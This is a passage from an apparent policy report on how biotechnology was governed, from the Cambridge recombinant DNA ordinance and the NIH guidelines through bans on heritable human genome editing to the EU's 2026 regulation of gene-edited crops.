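The council rejected Vellucci's amendment for a total ban, then passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted in favour (The Harvard Crimson, *DNA Is Here to Stay*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every laboratory in the city, including those of private firms. It banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, and it required laboratories to check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria survived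 in their workers. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. If the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

The Cambridge moratorium annoyed Harvard's researchers, who said that a team in California had made a discovery they could have pursued themselves. Scientists had accepted the 1974 pause partly because their rivals stopped too, but the Cambridge one applied to only two universities.

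### The bills that died in Congress

Other towns passed their own rules, as did Maryland and New York. Many researchers did not want different rules in every town and, in the spring of 1977, urged Congress to set one national standard. They soon regretted some of the results. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created an 11-member commission, including six non-biologists, to license laboratories. Scientists who broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

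Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, organised more than two dozen scientific societies behind a common set of principles. According to Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, they thought the commission would be a needless bureaucracy, and that the Senate bill gave laypeople too much power and exaggerated the danger. Halvorson said that four years of experiments had either reduced the bacteria's ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. Most of the societies' principles were compatible with a milder House bill, which left the rules to the health department.

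The House bill, H.R. 11192, led to a dispute over preemption, a federal law's power to displace state and local rules. Under the bill, a city that wanted stricter rules would have needed the health secretary's permission. Harvard, still upset over its dealings with Cambridge, lobbied hard for this clause. With two other universities it formed Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Kennedy defended the right of cities to set stricter rules. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in June 1978 that Senate aides doubted Kennedy's bill could pass without some form of preemption, and that Kennedy was losing interest in the bill.

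Both bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 such bills between 1976 and 1978, none of which became law. It suggests that Congress felt little demand for regulation and could already see the technology's promise, since scientists had used it to make human insulin by 1978. Lobbying hurt the Kennedy bill, but it doesn't explain why the House bill failed, because universities wanted a version of it. The dispute over preemption and the fading alarm probably explain more of the House bill's failure. Private firms still faced no binding federal safety rule written for this research.

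### How the rules loosened

Scientists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the E. coli strain K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. In December 1978 the NIH issued looser guidelines and added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. It lowered the requirements for much K-12 work in January 1980 and exempted research with the strain in July 1981. Because about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, the exemption freed most of the field from the rules.

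In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making what remained of the guidelines a voluntary code. The committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17–3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Critics thought the NIH had moved too fast. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that the agency was weakening the rules with no programme to measure the risks. King had a point about the order of events, because the NIH published its plan for such a programme in April 1979, four months after it first relaxed the rules. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth suspected that the agency wanted softer standards in place before Congress could act. The NIH denied this, and its committee had begun the revision before the House bill existed, though after the Senate's first hearings on S. 1217.

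In 1991, Fredrickson wrote that none of the feared hazards had appeared. The years of strict containment are weak evidence that the research was safe without precautions, since the precautions themselves might have prevented an accident. The decade after 1981 is stronger evidence because most laboratories were then working without them.

### Responsible restraint or narrow self-regulation

Admirers see the episode as a model because scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, resumed under strict conditions and relaxed them as they learned more. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke at Asilomar, called the moratorium a moral precedent for science. Fredrickson's largely favourable account deserves some caution, since he issued the guidelines as NIH director.

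Critics object that molecular biologists made a public decision among themselves. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, argued in an open letter to the conference that the profession could not regulate this work wisely on its own. Kennedy complained that the participants had made public policy in private. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it promoted the research it oversaw.

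However, Asilomar failed to keep politicians out. Time's *Doomsday* described how the conference set off scare headlines, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. A wider guest list probably would not have changed the safety rules much. The Cambridge residents had no stake in the research and heard its opponents at length, yet they ended up close to the NIH's position.

The critics have a stronger case about the agenda. The conference concentrated on what might escape from a laboratory and did not settle who should own or profit from engineered organisms, or whether anyone should use the technique to alter human beings. The NIH committee turned to gene transfer into patients only in 1983, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the harder question of changing embryos remained open. The narrow agenda also made agreement possible, since 150 biologists could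 agree on types of safety cabinet in four days but would probably not have agreed on whether to alter human heredity.

### Why the pause held

Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. Their leaders knew one another, and several of the most advanced had signed the letter, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have faced disapproval from the people who judged their papers and grant applications. The list was short enough that most researchers could carry on with other work. Anderson's trouble with the missing word shows how much depended on the list's exact wording.

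The letter didn't specify who would decide when scientists had evaluated the hazards well enough to end the pause. The call for a meeting early in 1975 gave the field a date and a group of people who could decide. Without it, the pause might have dragged on, or collapsed as impatient researchers drew their own conclusions about the hazards.

The NIH mattered more after the moratorium than during it. Because it funded so much of the research, it could quickly turn a conference statement into enforceable conditions without Congress. It had no such power over companies, and in 1978 the Harvard biologist George Wald pointed out that researchers could escape the guidelines by taking private money. Little private money was available in 1974, when the technique had no practical use, which limits the episode's value as a precedent for AI developers' 2026 statement on pacing.

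## Heritable human genome editing: national bans, a US spending rider and British licensing

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left open whether anyone should use genetic engineering to alter human heredity, which nobody could do then. In 2012 researchers turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap tool for editing DNA, and in April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos in the laboratory. Many governments had already banned starting a pregnancy with an altered embryo. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues looked for rules in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited it and none explicitly permitted it.

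These bans take quite different legal forms, and the form affects both what else a ban stops and how hard it is to lift.

### Treating a patient and changing a lineage

In CRISPR-Cas9, the classic version of the tool, a guide molecule matches a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme cuts there. The cell repairs the cut, and researchers can supply a template for it to copy. Sometimes the enzyme cuts in the wrong place or the repair deletes DNA, and occasionally the cell loses a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands and makes fewer of these errors.

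Gene editing can treat a patient by changing their blood or liver cells. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, approved a treatment of this kind for sickle cell disease. A mistake could harm or kill the patient, but the patient's children would be very unlikely to inherit it. An edit to a newly fertilised egg can reach every cell of the future person, including those that make eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit the change and any errors.

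Edited embryos are also hard to check because editing often changes some cells but not others, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it implants an embryo, and those few may be sound when the rest are not. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes this as the problem that better tools have not yet solved.

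The medical need for heritable editing is narrow. When two healthy parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when a child inherits two faulty copies, about three quarters of their embryos will not have the disease, and a fertility clinic can identify and implant one of those. Editing offers more than testing mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have sickle cell disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that couples in that position have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands for sickle cell disease.

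### Four legal routes

| | What the rule forbids | Who enforces it | Embryo editing in the laboratory | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | Interventions that aim to change the genome of descendants | Each member state, under its own law | Left largely to national law | Amending the treaty, or leaving it |
| US spending rider (December 2015) | Clinical trials with heritably altered embryos | The FDA | Lawful in many states, but without federal money | Omitting one clause from a yearly spending law |
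| British embryology law (1990, amended 2008) | Implanting an embryo with altered DNA, except in mitochondrial donation | The courts, with up to ten years in prison | Needs a licence; 14-day limit | A new act of Parliament |
| Chinese criminal law (in force March 2021) | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo | The courts, with up to seven years in prison | Allowed under ethical guidelines; 14-day limit | Amending the criminal code |

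The Oviedo Convention is a treaty on human rights and medicine from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Under Article 13, doctors may modify a person's genome only if the "aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". A therapy that accidentally alters a patient's sperm does not break this rule, because the alteration was not its aim. By 2022 the convention bound 29 countries, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Britain and Germany never joined, but Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes that both have national bans.

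Scientists who wanted Article 13 loosened had a chance in November 2020, when a Council of Europe committee began re-examining it. In June 2021 the committee concluded that the conditions for changing the article "were not met" (text reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society). It then issued clarifications, including some on research, but left the prohibition unchanged (Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*).

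Congress had to write its spending rider on heritable genome editing around a default in US drug law. A company that wants to test a treatment on people applies to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Merely denying the FDA money to review applications might therefore have let trials start unexamined. The clause now in force (U.S. Congress, 2026) stops the agency from even acknowledging an application for a trial of heritable editing and says that any such application shall be "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin.

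The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed Britain's fertility clinics and every project that uses human embryos for research since 1991. In February 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan's team, then at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit embryos that the researchers would never implant. Ten years later her group, now at Cambridge, used base editing to show that embryos without a gene called NANOG cannot form the cells that become the body. According to the University of Cambridge, the team kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, and clinical use of the method would be illegal in Britain.

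In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although clinics can already prevent fathers from passing on the virus. China forbade the work only in ministerial guidelines, which carried no criminal penalty. A court instead convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. The case also revealed a third edited child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

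The new criminal provision followed a year later, with sentences of up to three years for serious cases and three to seven years for especially serious ones. Someone who repeated He's experiment might therefore not get a much longer sentence than he did, but prosecutors would no longer need to base the case on missing medical qualifications.

### The twelve days in 2019

In 2019, when Democrats held the House of Representatives, Sanford Bishop of Georgia chaired the subcommittee that writes the FDA's spending bill. He removed the embryo rider from the following year's draft, which the subcommittee approved on 23 May.

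Dropping the rider would not have legalised edited babies, because the FDA would have gone back to judging each trial and could have refused them all.

On 4 June Robert Aderholt of Alabama, the Republican who had introduced the rider, proposed an amendment in the full Appropriations Committee to restore it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports the debate. Nita Lowey, the Democratic chairwoman, said Congress had first added the rider without debate. She called it a "blanket denial" that kept the FDA from considering individual cases on their merits, and thought the committees that write health policy should decide the matter, but she accepted the amendment. Bishop said he had been torn, but colleagues had persuaded him that the rider was a useful safeguard until those committees acted.

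Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat and breast cancer survivor, drew on her own experience to argue for allowing research. She carries a mutation that raises the risk of the disease and may have passed it to her children, and she hoped that science could one day remove it from her family line. Jeff Fortenberry, the subcommittee's senior Republican, has a daughter who had needed 12 operations for heart defects. He credited medicine with her survival but warned against leaving such research to "maverick bioengineers".

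Wasserman Schultz's case is a weak argument for editing, though others made it too. A person with one copy of such a mutation passes it to about half of their embryos, so testing can already find embryos without it. The committee spent little time on such distinctions.

Aderholt's amendment passed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The committee then approved the whole $155 billion bill by 29 votes to 21 along party lines, even though members had agreed on the embryo clause. Several Democrats said they backed the ban reluctantly and asked other committees to study mitochondrial replacement, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019).

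He Jiankui had made his announcement six months earlier, and nobody on the committee wanted to be responsible for the first American case. The FDA was not an obvious choice to make the decision, since it judges whether treatments are safe and effective and has no mandate to consider whether society wants them. The HFEA's remit does include such questions. Supporters of the ban saw the vote as a narrow escape. In *What Rider?*, the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, urged readers to pay attention to what had nearly happened.

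The committees that Lowey and Bishop were waiting for have still not replaced the rider with a permanent law.

### Why the rider survives its own expiry

Although it was written to expire, the embryo rider has been law for every fiscal year since 2016. It is part of a law that Congress has to pass to keep the FDA and the Department of Agriculture running. When Congress cannot agree on a new spending law, it extends the old one, including the rider. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was a stand-alone law, so it ended when legislators failed to renew it.

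The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* describes standard provisions that extend last year's funding on the terms of last year's laws and prevent agencies from using the money to start new activities. The rider therefore stays in force unless an opponent gets its deletion through both chambers. A member who proposes the deletion also takes the blame for whatever a clinic does next, as Bishop seems to have realised within two weeks.

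The latest renewals followed this pattern. Donald Trump signed the 2026 spending law for the FDA on 12 November 2025, and it ran until 30 September 2026 (McDermott+, *Government Funding*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 the House passed a 2027 bill that again included the clause (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). That bill had not become law, so Congress passed a stopgap, which Trump signed on 2 September (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026). The House had approved the stopgap by 370 votes to 48, and it extends current spending to 11 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). The rider therefore needs another extension within days, and will almost certainly get one. Democrats take over the Senate in January, but a committee with a Democratic majority restored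 the clause in 2019.

The rider is vulnerable to government shutdowns because it depends on a yearly spending law. The FDA's annual funding lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the rider arguably lapsed with it. Nobody is known to have tried to use the gap, and the FDA could still have put a trial on hold.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and America

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have 37 genes of their own. Children inherit these genes only from their mothers, and faults in them can cause fatal disease of the heart, brain or muscles. In the method that British doctors use, a clinic fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg, removes the chromosomes from both, and puts the parents' chromosomes into the donor's egg. The child gets about 99.9% of its DNA from its parents and the rest from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her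 own children, so the change is heritable.

Britain and the United States faced this technique in the same year, with the same evidence, and did opposite things.

In 2008 Parliament amended the embryology law so that clinics could implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, but gave ministers power to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease, subject to a vote in both houses. Expert panels convened by the HFEA then reviewed the safety evidence three times, and the authority ran a public consultation. On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, with MPs free to vote as they wished. Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to delay them.

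It helped that the health department defined "genetic modification" as changes to the DNA in the cell's nucleus, because ministers could then say that mitochondrial donation did not count. Critics called this a dodge, and some supporters of the treatment agreed. They had a point, since the donor's genes can pass to later generations. But MPs knew what the technique did, and they voted on it specifically.

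The vote led to a two-stage system in which the HFEA licenses clinics and then approves each patient, who must face a significant risk of having a child with serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA agreed to accept applications in December 2016 and licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women it had treated with this method had given birth to eight babies, all healthy at birth. Faulty DNA made up 0 to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood, below the level at which doctors expect disease.

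In the United States, the FDA had asked a committee of the national academies whether trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical. The committee said yes in February 2016, provided that clinics began with male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. But Congress had already blocked such trials about seven weeks earlier, when it added the rider in December 2015. The rider's words "heritable genetic modification" covered mitochondrial donation as well as gene editing. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had an embryo made with the technique implanted in a patient in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. The FDA later told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

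The rider's main practical effect has probably been on mitochondrial donation, which its sponsors hardly discussed. In 2015 Gráinne Gorman and colleagues estimated that women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease have about 778 births a year in the United States. Many of those women could have a healthy child through embryo testing, so fewer need a donor, but their number almost certainly exceeds the dozen or fewer births that could hypothetically benefit from embryo editing.

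This is the closest these fights come to a controlled comparison, but the two countries differ in other ways. American politicians treat embryos as part of the dispute over abortion, while most British MPs do not, and Congress had no regulator like the HFEA to hand the matter to. Opponents of the British vote also feared that it would lead to edited babies. Nearly 12 years later it has not, because Parliament has kept the ban on altering nuclear DNA. Eight infants are too few, and too young, to establish that the treatment is safe, but Britain is collecting evidence on its safety, which the United States cannot do at home.

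### A moratorium or a path to use

Scientists have meanwhile argued over what rule to set for themselves. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-therapy company, and four colleagues asked researchers to stop editing human eggs, sperm and embryos altogether. A week later a group that included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, both signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, discouraged attempts at a pregnancy but supported laboratory research. An international summit in Washington that December took a similar position. It concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until safety was settled and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour, but did not explain how to recognise such a consensus.

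He Jiankui broke with that position three years later, and the field divided over how to respond. In March 2019 *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by the Broad Institute geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others from seven countries, called on governments to pledge publicly not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave perhaps two years' notice of its plans, explained its reasons and judged that its people broadly agreed. Research that did not involve pregnancies could continue.

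Berg signed the call for a moratorium, but Baltimore did not, because he thought a formal moratorium would be hard to change as the science advanced. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent CRISPR editing, also did not sign. She said that the proposed pause was in effect already in place and that she preferred strict regulation.

The other camp got its fullest statement in September 2020, when a commission of the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society reported. It agreed that nobody should attempt a pregnancy yet, since no one could reliably make a precise edit without unwanted changes. But it went on to describe what a first use could look like:

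- The disease must be serious and caused by a single gene.
- The edit must restore a version of the gene that is common in the population and known to be harmless.
- Clinics must not edit and implant embryos that did not have the disease-causing genes in the first place.
- The parents must have no other way, or only a very poor chance, of having a healthy child who is genetically theirs.

In 2019 and 2020 the two camps would have forbidden the same things, but they disagreed about what should happen next. Supporters of a moratorium feared that a list of criteria would shift the question from whether to edit heritable genomes to how, and that a determined researcher could claim to have met the criteria. He Jiankui had reportedly believed that he was following an earlier academies' report from 2017. Supporters of a defined path answered that without technical standards nobody can tell when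 a pause should end, and that families need to know what evidence would be enough.

The second camp has the stronger case on safety, where the conditions can be precise. The third criterion, for example, is demanding because clinics usually have to inject the editing tool before they can test an embryo, which means treating healthy embryos along with affected ones. The moratorium was more specific on consent, because it specified that each country would decide and how much notice it had to give. Opinion polls will not settle the question of consent. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries favoured editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth. In 16 of those countries, a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, according to Undark.

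No government adopted the Lander proposal as such. In March 2023 the organisers of the third international summit, in London, repeated that the evidence of safety was missing and the public debate unfinished. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies, called for a ten-year international moratorium. The alliance represents companies that edit patients' cells, and another scandal over gene-edited babies would harm those companies. The three organisations also estimated in their editorial that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", which is longer than the moratorium they proposed.

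### Companies and embryos, 2025–26

The call for a pause did not deter investors. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) about Manhattan Project, the first company to announce publicly that it planned to make edited babies. It changed its name to Manhattan Genomics, said it would press for changes to the rider, and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics in New York, aiming to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

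A better-funded rival, Preventive, has investors including Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating conditions. Bootstrap Bio advertises editing for intelligence and height as well as for disease. That worries people who accept the medical case, because there are too few patients with no alternative to support a business. Max Berry, co-founder of another company, told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that editing disease genes brought no real benefit and that the technique was only for enhancement. Most geneticists doubt that it would work for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes.

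Estimates of when the technique will be ready vary. Berry thought a well-funded team could do it abroad within one or two years. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that it was three to five years away.

The strongest new evidence came in June 2026 from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, which used base editing on single-cell human embryos. The edited embryos had no chromosomal abnormalities and few small errors, but most were mosaic, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editing tool as RNA instead of protein. Egli's group called clinical use premature. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in Scientific American that the embryos had no disease for the edit to fix.

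Niakan's study in Britain appeared in the same month and used the same kind of tool, but her team needed a licence from a public authority. Egli's team had consent from the donors and approval from review boards, but according to the bioethicist Megan Allyse, no law requires American universities to put privately funded work of this kind through such reviews. The US government won't pay for research on embryos, so companies and foundations do. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic tests for embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's work, according to Zimmer (2026). That stage includes editing embryos of about 100 cells, which clinics can already test, so clinics might one day be able to avoid editing healthy embryos.

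The rider allows this research but blocks the trial that would follow. Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has suggested getting around it through state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use unapproved treatments. The plan looks weak because these laws generally cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial in people, which the rider prevents. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

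Working abroad is a simpler way to avoid the US rider. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, and Bootstrap Bio has discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. If a company edited and implanted an embryo entirely overseas, the FDA would receive no application, so the rider, which makes the agency ignore such applications, would not apply.

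## Gene-edited crops in European law

Biologists edit crops with the same tools they use on embryos. The EU has never banned genetically modified (GM) crops, and farmers may grow any that pass an official approval procedure. But only one new farm crop has passed since the end of 1998, and nobody grows it any more. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants need the same approval. Lawmakers took until June 2026 to agree to exempt most of them, and the new rules do not apply until July 2028.

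### A licence that hardly anyone obtained

A company that wants to sell GM maize seed in the EU has to go through these steps.

1. It sends a national authority a dossier with studies of toxicity, allergies and environmental effects, a method for detecting the plant, and a plan for monitoring it after release.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the dossier. It has six months to give an opinion, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data.
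3. The Commission drafts a decision, normally within three months.
4. A committee of member states votes on the draft. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, and if neither side has one, an appeal committee votes again.
5. If the appeal committee also deadlocks, the Commission decides alone.
6. An approval lasts ten years and can be renewed. Products from the crop must carry a GM label.

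EFSA only advises, whereas Britain's embryo regulator decides on applications itself, so European governments could stop a crop that had met the scientific standard. The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell 1507, an insect-resistant maize, for cultivation, and EFSA gave it favourable opinions. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When governments voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed the maize, but that was not enough to reject it under the weighted voting rules of the time. The Commission should then have approved it but never did.

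Only two GM crops have mattered on European farms. MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, won approval in 1998, and farmers grow it mainly in Spain and Portugal. Amflora, a starch potato from the German company BASF, won approval in 2010 after almost 14 years. BASF withdrew it from Europe in 2012, and a court annulled the approval the next year because the Commission had skipped a procedural step.

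The same procedure has approved dozens of GM crops for import, because European livestock farmers depend on foreign soya. Governments deadlocked over those crops too, but the Commission used its power to approve them. The licensing requirement worked as a ban only where no powerful industry needed the product. Weak demand also played a part. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to GM crops, attributes the near absence of these crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market.

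In March 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting governments opt out. A state can ask a company to leave its territory out of an application. If the company refuses, the state can ban the crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, as long as the ban does not contradict EFSA's risk assessment. By that October, 17 countries and parts of two others had asked for exclusion. The AI Act does the reverse for live facial recognition, which stays banned until a country opts in to allowing it. The Commission had hoped that governments with a ban at home would stop blocking crops for everyone else, but the EU has approved no new crop for cultivation since.

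### The ruling of 2018

EU law defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempts plants bred by mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover newer methods. On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice agreed, holding that the exemption applied only to methods with a long safety record and so did not cover techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since the 2001 law.

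Under the court's ruling, a wheat plant with a mutation caused by radiation needed no licence, but one with the identical mutation made by CRISPR did. The ruling had a sound legal basis, since the preamble to the 2001 law refers to the long safety record of the exempt techniques. But it was hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can tell the two plants apart. In 2019 the governments asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the law was not fit for gene-edited plants.

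### Two categories

The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023. It covers plants whose DNA breeders have altered at chosen places, and plants that have received DNA from a species they could cross with. The EU calls the methods used to make these plants "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. Plants with DNA from species they could not cross with, such as maize with a bacterial gene, would stay under the old licensing rules.

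The proposal split NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the GM rules, while category 2 plants still need authorisation. An annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets out the final criteria for category 1.

- Each edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number.
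- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits.
- Breeders may insert longer sequences only if these already exist in plants they could cross with the crop. The insertion must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in such plants.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it can have 120, and a potato, with four, can have 80.
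- The breeder must not have intended to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

A company that wants to market a category 1 plant sends its evidence to EFSA, which has 30 working days to say whether the plant meets the criteria. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. Member states still have a committee, but it can only advise. The new law thus removes the vote that had stalled the old licence. It also removes the safety assessment, since the check explicitly involves no assessment of risk.

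The law keeps the old procedure for category 2 crops but eases it. Applicants may need less data, and crops with useful traits such as drought tolerance can get a faster assessment. Governments can still ban the cultivation of category 2 crops.

### Is a plant that could have been bred safe?

Opponents say the criteria measure the wrong thing. Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering, objects in *Majority of EU Member States in favour of deregulation of NGT plants* (2025) that almost all NGT plants will escape environmental risk assessment. Meunier (2026), in *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NTGs*, calls the criteria unscientific. The number of changes is a poor guide to what a plant does, since one altered DNA letter can disable a gene and a hundred others may have no effect.

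Supporters answer that conventional breeding has the same gap. Breeders have for decades used radiation, which scatters mutations at random, without a risk assessment. That is a good argument for treating a plant with two or three small edits like any other new variety. It is weaker for wheat with 120 edits, because conventional breeding could produce each of those changes but could hardly produce them all together. An edited food still needs a safety assessment under the EU's rules on novel foods if editing significantly changes its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances.

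The last criterion does not follow from equivalence. Conventional breeders can also make herbicide-tolerant crops, and these do not need a GM licence. According to the regulation itself, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Lawmakers still excluded the edited ones, partly because the EU wants to cut pesticide use.

### Patents

The hardest dispute was about who would own the seeds. EU plant variety rights let a breeder use a competitor's variety to develop a new one. If the variety contains a patented edited trait, the breeder may experiment with it in countries that allow this, but needs the patent holder's consent to sell the result. Plants from natural breeding cannot be patented in Europe, as IPKat's *European Parliament votes to exclude gene edited plants from patentability* (2024) explains, but edited ones can. Small breeders feared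 that companies would be able to patent edited plants even though safety law treated them as conventional.

On 7 February 2024 the Parliament backed the two categories by 307 votes to 263, with 41 abstentions, and added a full ban on patents for NGT plants, according to Managing IP's *European Parliament backs ban on patents for NGT plants*. It also wanted labels on all products made from these plants.

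Seed and pesticide companies wanted the law without the patent ban, as did Copa-Cogeca, the main federation of European farm organisations and co-operatives. More than 30 Nobel laureates had signed an open letter in favour of loosening the rules. Friends of the Earth, small farmers' unions, the organic movement's federation IFOAM Organics Europe, and the Austrian seed-saving association Arche Noah opposed the law. Austria, Hungary, Croatia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia also opposed it throughout.

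### Poland changes sides

The Council could not agree on a position in 2024. More than half of the governments supported the proposal, but they represented less than the required 65% of the EU's population. Germany abstained, and Poland opposed the proposal because it wanted stronger protection against patents.

Poland took over the Council's rotating presidency in January 2025 and had to find a compromise. It first proposed letting countries ban category 1 plants on their territory. Several delegations replied that this would not solve the patent problem, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states could move closer to a compromise*. The successful version kept patents legal but required applicants to disclose them in a public database. Applicants could also say whether the patent holder would license the plant on fair terms.

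European Biotechnology's *Poland breaks opposition to EU NGT deregulation* reports that supporters in the previous vote represented 57.56% of the EU's population, and that Poland's 8.37% brought them to 65.93%. The governments' ambassadors approved the text on 14 March 2025.

IFOAM Organics Europe's *Council reached worrisome position on NGT Proposal* instead credits Belgium, which had abstained before but voted yes that day. Belgium attached four conditions: a total ban on patents, traceability through the whole supply chain, a basis for measures to keep all NGT crops separate from other crops, and a risk assessment for each plant. The final law did not meet them. Belgium abstained in the last vote, in April 2026, but the law still passed, so Poland's vote mattered more.

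### The deal of December 2025

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reached a provisional deal at their fourth trilogue on 3 December 2025. The Council's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2025) records the Parliament's concessions.

| Issue | What Parliament had wanted | What the deal says |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | A ban for all NGT plants | Allowed, with disclosure, a voluntary code of conduct and a study of their effects |
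| Category 1 labels | On all products | On seed and other planting material only |
| Sustainability | A condition for entering category 1 | Two excluded traits, plus general monitoring |
| After approval | A monitoring plan for each category 1 plant, and power to withdraw its status | Neither; general emergency powers still apply |

The organic sector did better. Organic farmers may not use either category, but they will not lose their certification over accidental traces of category 1 plants. Governments also kept the right to ban category 2 crops, although the Commission had wanted to remove that right. They do not have the same right over category 1 crops, which are likely to be far more common.

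On 21 April 2026 the Council adopted the text with the votes of 18 states representing 66.59% of the population, according to Meunier. The six opponents voted against it, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained. Any supporter with at least 2% of the EU's population could have blocked the law by changing sides. France had helped the law pass by dropping its long-standing reservations after the Commission promised to uphold the deal.

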